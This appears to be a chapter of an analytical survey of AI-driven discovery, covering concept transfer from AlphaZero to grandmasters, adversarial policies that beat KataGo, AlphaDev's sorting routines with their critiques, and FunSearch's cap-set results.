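McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether people could learn something new from AlphaZero. Several of them then helped try to find out. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues reported this work first in a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), and later in a revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

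Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, which in practice means something that helps whoever learns it to solve a task. They represent it as a list of weights *v* on the activations in one layer. To find one, they take the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred from a position and compare it with lines that the search rated lower. They then look for the *v* with the smallest total weight that satisfies

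v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. Such a *v* measures something that AlphaZero's chosen plan has more of than the alternatives do. (For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed.) They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be ones it learned late in training.

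Most candidates found this way are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first tested whether they could teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating it. They trained this student on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's games could reproduce its weights more accurately than activations from human games could, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder. About 17 in every thousand candidates passed both filters. The second filter is only a rough test of novelty, because some players may know a concept that is missing from a sample of human games.

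In one of the resulting puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop directly to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the black king, and in one line this lets White sacrifice its queen several moves later for a lasting advantage. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. Players have long known how to provoke a weakness, but doing so to prepare a slow queen sacrifice may be new.

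Four grandmasters took part, named in the preprint as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
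| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after, a rise from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because with so many concepts flat or falling the usual formula gives at least 0.3. An error that large makes the gain much less certain, though it is still probably not due to chance.

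The larger problem is that the study had no control group. No grandmaster solved both sets of puzzles without the teaching, or after studying random positions from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues made the second comparison only for their student networks. The grandmasters may simply have realised that the answers tended to be quiet, counterintuitive moves and started to look for them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it less likely with players who routinely look for such moves. They call the result a proof of concept, which seems right. It is some evidence that very strong players can learn to predict AlphaZero's choices from a few examples, but the study did not test whether they won more games afterwards.

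### Weak opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

Learning from a program is also risky if the program is badly wrong in some positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found such positions for KataGo. They trained an adversary by having it play against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not see its weights, and its training took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

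The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. This is close to a technicality, so Wang and colleagues blocked such passes and trained a second adversary, which exploited a weakness in KataGo's ordinary play. It got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, which KataGo then failed to save from capture.

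The second adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It won 95.7 per cent when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of the games with ten million simulations per move.

Both adversaries beat KataGo, which beats professionals, yet they play Go badly and lose to human amateurs. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided. AlphaZero's design seems vulnerable too. Wang and colleagues cite an attack by Timbers and colleagues that won 90 per cent of games against an AlphaZero replica playing without search, and 65 per cent when the replica ran 800 simulations per move.

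Self-play probably explains the weakness. A program that trains against itself mostly sees positions that its own style of play leads to, so it can learn to avoid a mistake only if the copy it plays against tends to punish that mistake. If neither side attacks large rings, the value estimate gets little correction in positions that contain them. More search helps, but it relies on the same faulty estimate at the end of each line it examines.

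KataGo's victories are therefore good evidence that it plays reliably in positions that arise when strong players try to win in normal ways, but weak evidence about other legal positions, even though the same rules cover them all. Professional games presumably contain few of these rings, so the flaw is unlikely to have distorted Shin and colleagues' measure of decision quality much. It matters more to anyone who accepts a program's evaluation of an unusual position without checking it.

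KataGo's developer tried to remove the flaw by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested a version of KataGo trained on these positions, including some added in February 2024. The researchers trained an earlier adversary further, and it learned to build a larger, oblong ring. It won 56 per cent of games against the defended KataGo at 65,536 simulations per move. The lower win rate suggests that the extra training made the attack harder, but KataGo had not learned to protect rings in general.

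## What did AlphaDev find in sorting routines, and could other methods have found it?

DeepMind's AlphaDev adapts AlphaZero's search from choosing moves to writing very short programs. It takes advantage of how easy a short sorting routine is to check. Thirteen tests can show that a routine for sorting three numbers works on every possible input. Go has far too many positions to test a program on all of them, so a flaw like KataGo's can go unnoticed.

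Short sorting routines matter because programs usually sort a long list by splitting it into smaller pieces, so sorting a million numbers can run the routines for three, four or five numbers many thousands of times. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) reported several routines that were shorter or faster than the human versions used for comparison.

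### Sorting as a one-player game

A processor works on numbers held in a small set of storage slots called registers, and its basic commands are called assembly instructions. For sorting, AlphaDev mainly used instructions that copy a number, compare two numbers, or copy a number only if the last comparison gave a certain result (a conditional move). Some routines also needed instructions that jump to another part of the program.

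Mankowitz and colleagues treated writing a routine as a single-player game. The game starts with an empty program, and each move appends one instruction. A single wrong instruction can ruin an otherwise good program. The state consists of the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after it has run on the test inputs. The reward depends on how many outputs are correct and on either the program's length or its measured speed. The game stops after a fixed number of moves, and AlphaDev wins if it has produced a correct, fast program.

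As in AlphaZero, a neural network guides the search with policy and value estimates. AlphaDev's network makes two value estimates, one for correctness and one for speed. The search relies on the predicted speed, so the researchers had to time fewer than 0.002 per cent of the programs it generated. Training took at most two days and used up to 16 cores of Google's specialised chips for learning, plus up to 512 processes to play the games.

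### What the correctness tests guarantee

Three numbers can come in 13 different orders if ties count. Six of these have no ties, six have exactly two equal numbers, and one has all three equal. Mankowitz and colleagues tested every candidate routine for sorting three numbers on all 13. Four numbers have 75 such orders, and five have 541.

For routines that always sort the same number of items, these tests amount to a proof. The routines only copy and compare their inputs, so they must treat 500, 200, 700 exactly as they treat 5, 2, 7. Thirteen tests therefore cover all 2^96 possible inputs of three 32-bit numbers.

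A smaller set of tests could have missed an incorrect program. A theorem called the zero-one principle states that a sorting network, a standard kind of sorting routine explained below, sorts every list correctly if it sorts every list of zeros and ones. The theorem does not hold for assembly programs in general. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that correctly sorts every four-item list of zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1.

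The guarantee also doesn't apply to everything AlphaDev worked on. For VarInt, a routine that decodes numbers stored in a compact format, the tests were 80 examples chosen to cover common uses.

### The swap move

A sorting network is a fixed list of comparators, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The comparisons are the same for every input, so the program needs no branches, which are points where it can take one of two paths. Processors predict which path a program will take, and a wrong prediction slows it down.

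A network for three numbers A, B and C can compare B with C, then A with C, then A with B. Given 5, 7, 2, the first comparator produces 5, 2, 7, the second changes nothing, and the third produces 2, 5, 7.

On x86 processors, which AlphaDev targeted, each comparator takes four instructions: a copy, a comparison and two conditional moves. Sorting three numbers takes three comparators, or 12 instructions, plus 6 to read and write the numbers, for a total of 18, which was the human benchmark. The same arithmetic gives the benchmarks of 28 instructions for four numbers, which need five comparators, and 46 for five numbers, which need nine.

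AlphaDev sorted three numbers with 17. After the first comparator, B is at most C. The last two comparators then produce these outputs:

- first: min(A, B, C)
- middle: max(min(A, C), B)
- last: max(A, C)

Since B is at most C, the smallest of the three values must be A or B. The swap move therefore computes the first output as min(A, B) instead of min(A, B, C). With A = 5, B = 2 and C = 7, the outputs are min(5, 2) = 2, max(min(5, 7), 2) = 5 and max(5, 7) = 7.

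The substitution saves an instruction because the ordinary network copies min(A, C) into a register before comparing it with B, while AlphaDev's version leaves A in that register. If A is at most C, then A and min(A, C) are equal. If A is greater than C, it is also greater than B, and B will overwrite the register anyway. *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (Justine, 2023), a programmer's analysis of the published code, shows that the whole discovery is one copy instruction that can be deleted from an 18-instruction program.

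The shortcut works only after the first comparator. If the last two steps received 5, 7, 2 directly, they would return 5, 7, 5 and lose the 2.

In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, Mankowitz and Michi (2023) compare the swap move to AlphaGo's move 37 because it "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut". The swap move is a much smaller idea than move 37 and much easier to judge, since anyone can prove that it works.

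### The copy move and the variable sorts

The copy move comes from a network for eight numbers. One part of it takes four values and computes, among other things, max(B, min(A, C, D)). Earlier comparisons guarantee that D is at least min(A, C), so D can't change the result. If A = 3, C = 6 and D = 4, for example, the minimum is 3 with or without D. The program can therefore compute max(B, min(A, C)) instead, which also saves one instruction.

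AlphaDev wrote its routines for three to five numbers without seeing any existing ones. For six, seven and eight numbers, Mankowitz and colleagues guided a modified version with correct but less efficient programs. Its routines were three, two and one instructions shorter than the human benchmarks, respectively. The copy move appears to come from these runs, so the example programs may have helped AlphaDev find it.

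AlphaDev changed more of the structure in the variable sorts, which accept any list up to a given length. The human-written routine for up to four numbers checks the length and then runs a separate network for two, three or four. AlphaDev's version sorts the first three numbers whenever there are more than two. If there is a fourth, a simplified routine then inserts it among the sorted three. This is the same idea as insertion sort, which beginners learn, and it lets the cases of three and four numbers share code.

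The table shows Mankowitz and colleagues' results. The lengths and times describe different programs because they come from separate runs, one that rewarded short programs and one that rewarded fast ones. The times are in processor cycles.

| Routine | Instructions, AlphaDev | Instructions, human | Time, AlphaDev | Time, human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 3 numbers | 17 | 18 | | |
| Exactly 4 numbers | 28 | 28 | | |
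| Exactly 5 numbers | 42 | 46 | | |
| Up to 3 numbers | 21 | 33 | 236,498 | 246,040 |
| Up to 4 numbers | 37 | 66 | 279,339 | 294,963 |
| Up to 5 numbers | 63 | 115 | 312,079 | 331,198 |
| VarInt decoding | 27 | 31 | 97,184 | 295,358 |

The variable sorts became 36 to 45 per cent shorter when AlphaDev optimized for length, but only 4 to 6 per cent faster when it optimized for speed. The difference makes sense because the human version contains several networks but runs only one on any given list. Length is a poor guide to speed once a program has branches. Among correct programs for sorting up to five numbers, Mankowitz and colleagues found a correlation of −0.68 between length and time, so shorter programs tended to be slower. In a programming competition task, AlphaDev's solution had 29 instructions and ran faster than the 13-instruction human one.

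AlphaDev's largest gain in the table was on VarInt, where its routine ran about three times as fast as the human benchmark. In the VarInt format, one bit of each byte signals whether another byte follows. Programs usually test that bit with one instruction and clear it with another, but AlphaDev found a single addition that does both.

### The speed gain in the LLVM library

Mankowitz and colleagues translated the routines for sorting three, four and five numbers into C++ and submitted them to libc++, the standard C++ library of the open-source LLVM project. The maintainers accepted them, making the first change to that part of the library in over a decade. DeepMind reported that sorting became up to 70 per cent faster for short sequences and about 1.7 per cent faster for sequences of more than 250,000 elements.

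The first figure applies when the whole task is to sort five numbers. In a long sort, most of the work happens outside the small routines, so even a large improvement in them makes little difference overall.

Mankowitz and colleagues tested three types of processor with three types of number. The time to sort five numbers fell by 59 to 79 per cent. For lists of 262,144 numbers, the results ranged from 2.8 per cent faster to 1.2 per cent slower, with no significant difference in one case. These nine results average a gain of about 1 per cent, so the published figure of 1.7 per cent is somewhat high.

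Most of the gain on short lists probably came from avoiding branches rather than from a new discovery. The clearest evidence is the routine for four numbers, which took 57 to 75 per cent less time than the old one even though AlphaDev saved no instructions there. The C++ version that Justine translated from the library's code is an ordinary network of five comparators. The old library code compiled into a program with many branches, and the new code avoids them. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the lack of branches and the swap move, but this routine doesn't use the swap move, so the move can't explain its gain.

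Programmers already knew that removing branches can speed up sorting. In *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*, Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015) used branch-free code from sorting networks for the short lists inside quicksort, a common method for long lists, and measured significant speed-ups. In *Engineering Faster Sorters for Small Sets of Items*, Bingmann, Marianczuk and Sanders (2020) studied how to implement such networks efficiently without special instructions. The AlphaDev project brought this known technique into a major library, which was useful even where the routine was not new.

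The benefit also depends on the surrounding program, and faster small routines don't always make it faster. Justine wrote a quicksort that used the new routines and measured 255 megabytes a second. When she removed them and let a simple insertion sort handle the short lists, the speed rose to 275. This was only one test on one computer.

AlphaDev also worked on hashing, which turns data into short codes so that a program can find it quickly. Mankowitz and Michi report a 30 per cent speed-up for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes, and the new function went into Abseil, an open-source code library. Their post doesn't explain what AlphaDev changed, so this result is harder to assess than the sorting results.

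### Stochastic and brute-force search

Mankowitz and colleagues compared AlphaDev with stochastic search, which makes random changes to a program and tends to keep the ones that improve it. Starting from an empty program, this method never found a correct sorting routine. In the worst case it tried 31 trillion programs, while AlphaDev never needed more than 12 million.

When the stochastic search started from a near-optimal sorting program instead, it matched AlphaDev's program lengths for three, four and five numbers and needed less computing time. So random editing could find the swap move if it began with the standard network, which programmers already had. For the variable sorts, AlphaDev found faster programs even when the stochastic search started from a near-optimal program.

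For three numbers, the AlphaDev team also ran a brute-force search over roughly 10^32 programs. The search took more than three days, and they concluded that it proved no program shorter than 17 instructions exists. They considered the same approach infeasible for four or more numbers.

### Superoptimizers before AlphaDev

Programs had found unexpected instruction sequences long before AlphaDev. *Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a program that looks for the shortest way to compute a function by trying every sequence of instructions, shortest first. To make this practical, it quickly rejects most wrong candidates with a probabilistic test. Massalin called some of the results "startling" because they used convoluted bit tricks and looked nothing like the original programs.

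Cox (2008), in *Superoptimizer*, reproduces one of them. It computes the sign of a number, which is −1, 0 or 1, with three instructions and no branches:

1. Set a register *d* to −1 if the number is negative and to 0 otherwise.
2. Negate the number. As a side effect, the processor sets its carry flag to 1 unless the number was 0.
3. Replace *d* with *d* + *d* + carry.

A positive number gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, zero gives 0 + 0 + 0 = 0, and a negative number gives −1 − 1 + 1 = −1. The trick, found by a search with no learning, uses a side effect of negation that most people would ignore. It is at least as odd as the swap move.

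Granlund and Kenner soon put the method to practical use. In *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler* (1992), they used a superoptimizer to help that widely used compiler avoid branches. But exhaustive search is hard to extend to long programs. Massalin's program took several hours to reach sequences of 12 instructions, and AlphaDev's routine for five numbers has 42.

### Faster searches for the same routines

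Ullrich and Hack (2024) ran the most thorough test of whether AlphaDev's learning was necessary, in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*. They leave out the instructions that read and write memory, so AlphaDev's 17-instruction routine counts as 11. They tried many existing methods on it before building their own.

Most of the existing methods that Ullrich and Hack ran failed, but several found a routine for sorting three numbers. A constraint solver, a general program for finding values that satisfy a set of conditions, found an 11-instruction routine in about four minutes, or in 874 milliseconds after they added two simple rules to narrow the search. None of the existing methods found a routine for four numbers.

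Like AlphaDev, Ullrich and Hack's method builds programs one instruction at a time, but it does so without a neural network. It tracks what a partial program does to every order of the inputs and prioritizes programs that leave fewer different orders to sort. It merges programs that behave identically and discards those that fall too far behind the best. Ullrich and Hack ran it on an ordinary laptop and compared its times with those reported for AlphaDev.

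| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ullrich and Hack's search | 0.097 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 11 minutes |
| AlphaDev | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | about 1,050 minutes |
| Stochastic search from a near-optimal program | 0.4 seconds | 0.6 seconds | about 345 minutes |

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning wasn't needed to find these routines, but weaker evidence that someone would have found them without AlphaDev. Ullrich and Hack knew that shorter routines existed and roughly how long they were, and they tuned their shortcuts to this one problem. They also put the best length for five numbers at about 33 instructions. Adding ten instructions to read and write the numbers gives 43, one more than AlphaDev's best. They didn't attempt the variable sorts, where AlphaDev's advantage over stochastic search was clearest.

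Ullrich and Hack counted 5,602 different 11-instruction routines for sorting three numbers, so AlphaDev's was one of many. For four numbers, they searched for two weeks and found no routine shorter than 20 instructions, the length of the ordinary network. AlphaDev failed to improve on the human benchmark for four numbers because no shorter routine exists with these instructions.

The count of 5,602 is too high, however, because Ullrich and Hack tested only inputs without ties. They reasoned that the order of equal numbers doesn't matter, but neither "move if less" nor "move if greater" moves anything when the numbers compared are equal, and this can leave the wrong number in a register. Justine's listing of the 17-instruction routine contains one "move if greater or equal". With "move if greater" in its place, the routine still sorts all six orders of three different numbers, but it turns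 2, 1, 1 into 2, 1, 2. The altered routine fits Ullrich and Hack's rules and passes their tests, so some of the routines they counted as correct are not. Their minimum lengths still hold, since any fully correct routine would also pass their tests.

### Shorter and faster routines outside AlphaDev's limits

Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, challenged the claim that no program for sorting three numbers has fewer than 17 instructions. He published one with 14, which uses a loop, and one with 15, which has no branches but looks up the final positions in a small table. Both are counterexamples to the claim as Mankowitz and colleagues worded it. They don't refute the narrower claim, which Ullrich and Hack confirmed, about programs made only of copies, comparisons and conditional moves.

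Neri also wrote a plain C++ version that ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's routine in his tests, even though two common compilers turn it into a longer program, with 18 instructions. He thinks someone had very likely written it before. Ullrich and Hack's measurements were less favourable to Neri. When they timed sorting three numbers on their own, the best of his routines took 7.1 milliseconds and AlphaDev's took 6.7. A simple handwritten C++ version took 6.6, the best routine from their own search took 5.8, and a version with branches took 27.7. The small differences among the first four can change with the processor and compiler, but the version with branches was clearly slower.

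A company called mimicry changed both the method and the instructions. Its routines work out where each number belongs and then move all the numbers there, instead of swapping pairs. In *Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* (2023), the company reports that a version for four numbers, using instructions that act on several numbers at once, needs 12 instructions and, by its own measurements, takes 43 to 69 per cent less time than AlphaDev's. Ullrich and Hack found a smaller advantage when the routines ran alone (8.8 milliseconds for mimicry's, 10.4 for AlphaDev's) and none inside quicksort (826 milliseconds against 822).

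### What people had fixed and what the search supplied

People chose the problem, the processor and the kinds of instruction, designed the tests, and decided whether to reward short programs or fast ones. They also wrote six rules to narrow the search, some to exclude illegal instructions and others to remove choices they considered redundant, such as the order in which a program reads memory or uses registers. These decisions limited what AlphaDev could find, since the shorter routines by Neri and mimicry use instructions or methods that its setup left out.

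The search found the sequences itself. For three to five numbers it had no sorting program to imitate, and nobody told it that a comparison can make a later copy unnecessary. Ullrich and Hack point out that standard compiler optimisations miss this because removing the instruction requires reasoning about minimums and maximums, which they don't do. Neither Ullrich and Hack nor Neri cite an earlier 17-instruction version, so the swap move may well have been new. Without an earlier forecast, it is hard to say whether it was surprising.

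People then worked out why the shorter sequences were correct and expressed them in C++. For sorting five numbers, they chose a 43-instruction program over the 42-instruction one because it led to better C++ code. Different compilers can turn that C++ into different instructions, so the programs people now run may not contain the exact sequences AlphaDev found.

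## What did FunSearch find in mathematics, and how much of it was the search's own?

AlphaDev searched for short programs that people wanted to run. FunSearch, which DeepMind published later in 2023, also searches for short programs, but mostly to get the mathematical objects they build. The programs are in ordinary Python, so mathematicians can read the best ones as well as use their output.

### Cap sets

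A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line, where a point in dimension *n* is a string of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different points lie on a line exactly when they sum to zero modulo 3, meaning that their digits in every position add up to a multiple of 3. This happens when the three digits in each position are all the same or all different. (In the card game SET, the 81 cards are the points of dimension 4, and a cap set is a group of cards that contains no "set".)

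In dimension 2, {00, 01, 10, 11} is a cap set. Each of the other five points completes a forbidden triple:

- 00 + 01 + 02
- 00 + 10 + 20
- 10 + 11 + 12
- 01 + 11 + 21
- 00 + 11 + 22

So no fifth point can be added to this set. Four is also the maximum in dimension 2, but in higher dimensions a set that can't be extended can be much smaller than the largest one.

In every dimension *n*, the points with no coordinate equal to 2 form a cap set of 2^*n* points. That gives 256 points in dimension 8, but much larger cap sets exist. The largest possible cap sets in dimensions 3 to 6 have 9, 20, 45 and 112 points. The maximum is unknown in dimensions 7 and 8, where the largest cap sets found before FunSearch had 236 and 496 points.

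### How the search works

FunSearch's skeleton adds points in order of priority and skips any that would complete a forbidden triple, so it can only produce valid cap sets. People supply the first priority function, which gives every point a priority of 0, and the skeleton breaks ties in numerical order. In dimension 2, it adds 00, 01, 10 and 11 and skips the rest, which produces the set above. In dimension 8, it produces the 256 points without a 2. Any improvement has to come from a better priority function.

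FunSearch then repeats these steps:

1. It picks two stored priority functions, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It puts them in a prompt as versions 0 and 1, with the better one second. The prompt ends with the opening lines of version 2, including a comment that calls it an improved version of version 1.
3. The language model writes the rest of version 2.
4. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function and counts the points in the result. For cap sets, each program gets 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory.
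5. If the program finishes and its output is valid, FunSearch stores the function with its score.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues used Codey, a Google language model for writing code, and did not train it further on these problems.

A search that always builds on its best program can get stuck on one that no small change improves. FunSearch therefore keeps ten separate populations, called islands. Every four hours it empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

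Within an island, FunSearch groups programs with identical scores and picks a group with probability proportional to exp(*s*/*T*), where *s* is the group's score. *T* starts at 0.1, falls towards zero over 30,000 programs, then resets to 0.1. At *T* = 0.1, a group whose cap sets are one point larger is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely to be picked. Each island therefore builds almost entirely on its highest-scoring programs, and most of the variety must come from keeping the islands separate.

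### Why search for programs

A direct search for a cap set in dimension 8 would have to decide whether to include each of 6,561 points separately. A priority function ranks all of them by one rule, so changing one line of its code can change the whole set. Most collections of points follow no pattern that a short program could describe, so a search that favours short programs rarely tries them. Skipping them helps only if the best collections do follow a pattern, which is true of many good constructions in combinatorics but not guaranteed.

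FunSearch's priority functions can be much shorter than the sets they help build. One of its later results contains 237,984 strings of 24 digits, and the priority function behind it is less than 20 lines long.

### The 512-point set

In dimensions 3 to 7, FunSearch matched the best known cap sets. In dimension 8, 4 of 140 runs found a 512-point set, 16 points larger than the previous record. That record came from a complicated way of combining smaller cap sets, which FunSearch had not been given.

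The set was more regular than Romera-Paredes and colleagues expected. None of the first 128 points contained a 0, the next 256 each had exactly four non-zero digits, and the last 128 each had five. They noticed this only because the program had listed the points in order of priority.

The researchers went back to the program to find out which points without a 0 were in the set. Its priorities depended heavily on whether a point had matching digits in positions 1 and 7, 2 and 6, and 3 and 5, counting from 0. The set contains exactly those points without a 0 in which at least two of these three pairs match. Similar rules, which took more analysis, describe the other 384 points. The researchers then wrote a short program that builds the set from these rules without any priorities. They also saw that the set closely resembles the Hill cap, the known 112-point set in dimension 6.

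In *AI Finds A Way*, Alexander Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, quotes the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg describing its solutions as "far conceptually richer than a mere list of numbers". Ellenberg is a co-author of the FunSearch paper. The description fits the 512-point set, although people had to do a lot of work to extract the concepts.

### The bound for high dimensions

Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap sets grow as the dimension increases than about their size in dimension 8. Pairing every point of one cap set with every point of another gives a cap set in a space whose dimension is the sum of the two. A 512-point set in dimension 8 therefore gives 512² points in dimension 16, 512³ in dimension 24, and so on. The size grows by a factor of 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, per dimension. The highest factor that any construction can approach is called the growth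 constant, or capacity.

The 512-point set did not improve the known bounds on this constant. *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (Tyrrell, 2022) had already shown that it is at least 2.2180, and even the 112-point Hill cap gives a lower bound of about 2.196. Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved the best upper bound, about 2.755, in 2017.

FunSearch improved the lower bound through a separate search for admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. An admissible set is a collection of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s. Each digit stands for one of three small cap sets, and each string lists the cap sets to multiply together. The final cap set is the union of these products. To prevent lines between different products, any three strings must have a position where their digits are, in any order, 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and either a 1 or a 2.

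FunSearch looked for sets of 12-digit strings, each with seven non-zero digits, in which no two strings have their non-zero digits in the same seven places. There are 792 ways to choose the places, so a complete set has 792 strings. FunSearch found a complete set in 3 of 5 runs, which raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

### A symmetry in the code

To help them understand the program that had built the 792 strings, Romera-Paredes and colleagues then ran FunSearch again with a slightly different score. The new score subtracted one millionth of a point for each string that the skeleton had to reject even though it ranked above some member of the set. The new program was longer, but its pattern was easier to see.

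The program compared the digit at each of the 12 positions only with the digits four and eight places earlier, wrapping round at the start. This produces the four groups of three mentioned earlier, such as positions 0, 4 and 8. Rotating the three digits in any group leaves a string's priority unchanged. The researchers still had to check that the set itself had this symmetry, because the skeleton skips some high-priority strings.

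All three successful runs found symmetric sets, though fewer than 1 per cent of complete sets of this kind are symmetric. If each run had picked a complete set at random, the chance that all three would be symmetric is less than one in a million. This is good evidence that FunSearch favours structured answers.

The researchers guessed that large symmetric sets might exist for longer strings, and rewrote the skeleton to search only for those. With symmetry, a group of three digits needs seven patterns instead of 27. This reduces the number of candidates for strings of 24 digits from 3^24 (about 282 billion) to 7^8 (about 5.8 million). The restricted search found a complete set of 3,003 strings with 15 digits, which gives a bound of 2.2194, and then the set of 237,984 strings, which gives 2.2202.

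About a fifth of the total gain therefore came before anyone read the program. The search found both the first symmetric sets and the larger ones, but people recognised the symmetry, guessed that it would extend to longer strings, and exploited it by changing the limits on what the search could express.

The new bound is the largest improvement in 20 years, as Romera-Paredes and colleagues say, but the only other improvement since Yves Edel's in 2004 was Tyrrell's. Edel's was more than three times as large as FunSearch's. Raising the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2202 closed about 0.4 per cent of the gap to the upper bound. The difference compounds with dimension, though, and in dimension 1,000 it multiplies the guaranteed size by about 2.7.

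### Corners, confusable symbols and bin packing

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also applied FunSearch to the corners problem, which is to find large sets of pairs (*x*, *y*) that contain no triple (*x*, *y*), (*x* + *d*, *y*), (*x*, *y* + *d*). Here *x*, *y* and *d* are strings of digits, and *d* is not zero. FunSearch raised the lower bound on the growth rate of the largest such sets from 3.391 to 3.421 for strings of 0s and 1s, and from 7 to 7.280 for strings of 0s, 1s and 2s.

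Another problem concerns the Shannon capacity of a graph, a measure of how much information a noisy channel can carry without error. Suppose that eleven symbols form a ring and a receiver can confuse each one with its two neighbours. The task is to find as many four-symbol messages as possible that the receiver can always tell apart. FunSearch found 754, and the previous best was 748. For rings of seven and nine symbols it only matched the best known results, though with simpler programs. None of these results seems to have improved the known bounds on the capacity itself.

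In online bin packing, items come one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin before the next arrives, using as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin with enough room. FunSearch's rules do this only when the fit is very tight. If an item of size 30 arrives and two bins have 38 and 70 units free, best fit uses the first and leaves a gap of 8, which may never be filled. A rule like FunSearch's would probably use the second bin and leave gaps of 38 and 40.

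On the largest test, with 100,000 items, Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that best fit used 3.79 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's rule used 0.03 per cent more. The gain was smaller on a standard collection of test problems, where the excess fell from 5.81 to 5.30 per cent on the smallest problems and from 4.94 to 2.47 per cent on the largest. They had developed each rule on items like those in its tests, so the results don't show how well the rules would work on very different items. The paper cites an earlier evolved rule that had already beaten best fit by using a record of past items.

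### Which parts of FunSearch mattered

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested changes to FunSearch on the search for the complete set of 3,003 strings, with five runs for each version.

| Version | Runs that found the complete set |
| --- | --- |
| Full FunSearch with Codey | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island instead of ten | 0 of 5 |
| The same starting prompt every time | 0 of 5 |
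| Model writes the whole ordering, not just the priorities | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder, an open model, instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random edits instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

Five runs are too few to distinguish 2 successes from 1 or even 0. The average set size is more informative, and it fell most when the researchers removed the priority-function skeleton or the reuse of earlier programs. StarCoder's sets were incomplete but still large enough to beat Tyrrell's bound, so the result doesn't depend on a particular language model.

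Random edits did much worse. The researchers had designed these edits with FunSearch's best programs in mind and kept having to add operations by hand. Even after more than 50 million programs, no run came within 240 strings of a complete set. The researchers still found the results better than expected, which suggests that the skeleton and the evolutionary loop contribute a lot to FunSearch's results.

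The researchers also compared FunSearch with a SAT solver, a general program that looks for values satisfying a list of logical conditions. Tyrrell had used such solvers for the previous record. The researchers ran 1,024 copies of the solver in parallel for at least 50 hours each. Without hints, the solver completed only the smallest of five admissible sets, while FunSearch completed four, including the set of 792 strings. The solver completed three with restrictions that Tyrrell had designed by hand, and FunSearch completed all five with the new symmetry.

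The comparison without hints is fair. In the comparison with hints, only FunSearch was given the symmetry. A solver restricted to symmetric sets would also have had a far smaller space to search, so the comparison can't show how much of FunSearch's lead at that size came from its method.

The researchers estimate that a run of two million programs would cost $800 to $1,400 on rented computers. If runs in dimension 8 cost about the same, finding a 512-point set, which took 35 runs on average, would cost $28,000 to $49,000.

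### Ernest Davis's criticism

The computer scientist Ernest Davis reviewed FunSearch in January 2024 in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (Davis, 2024). He calls the results "moderately interesting mathematically", as far as he can judge, and objects mainly to how DeepMind and the press presented them. *Technology Review*, for example, reported that a language model had solved a famous open problem.

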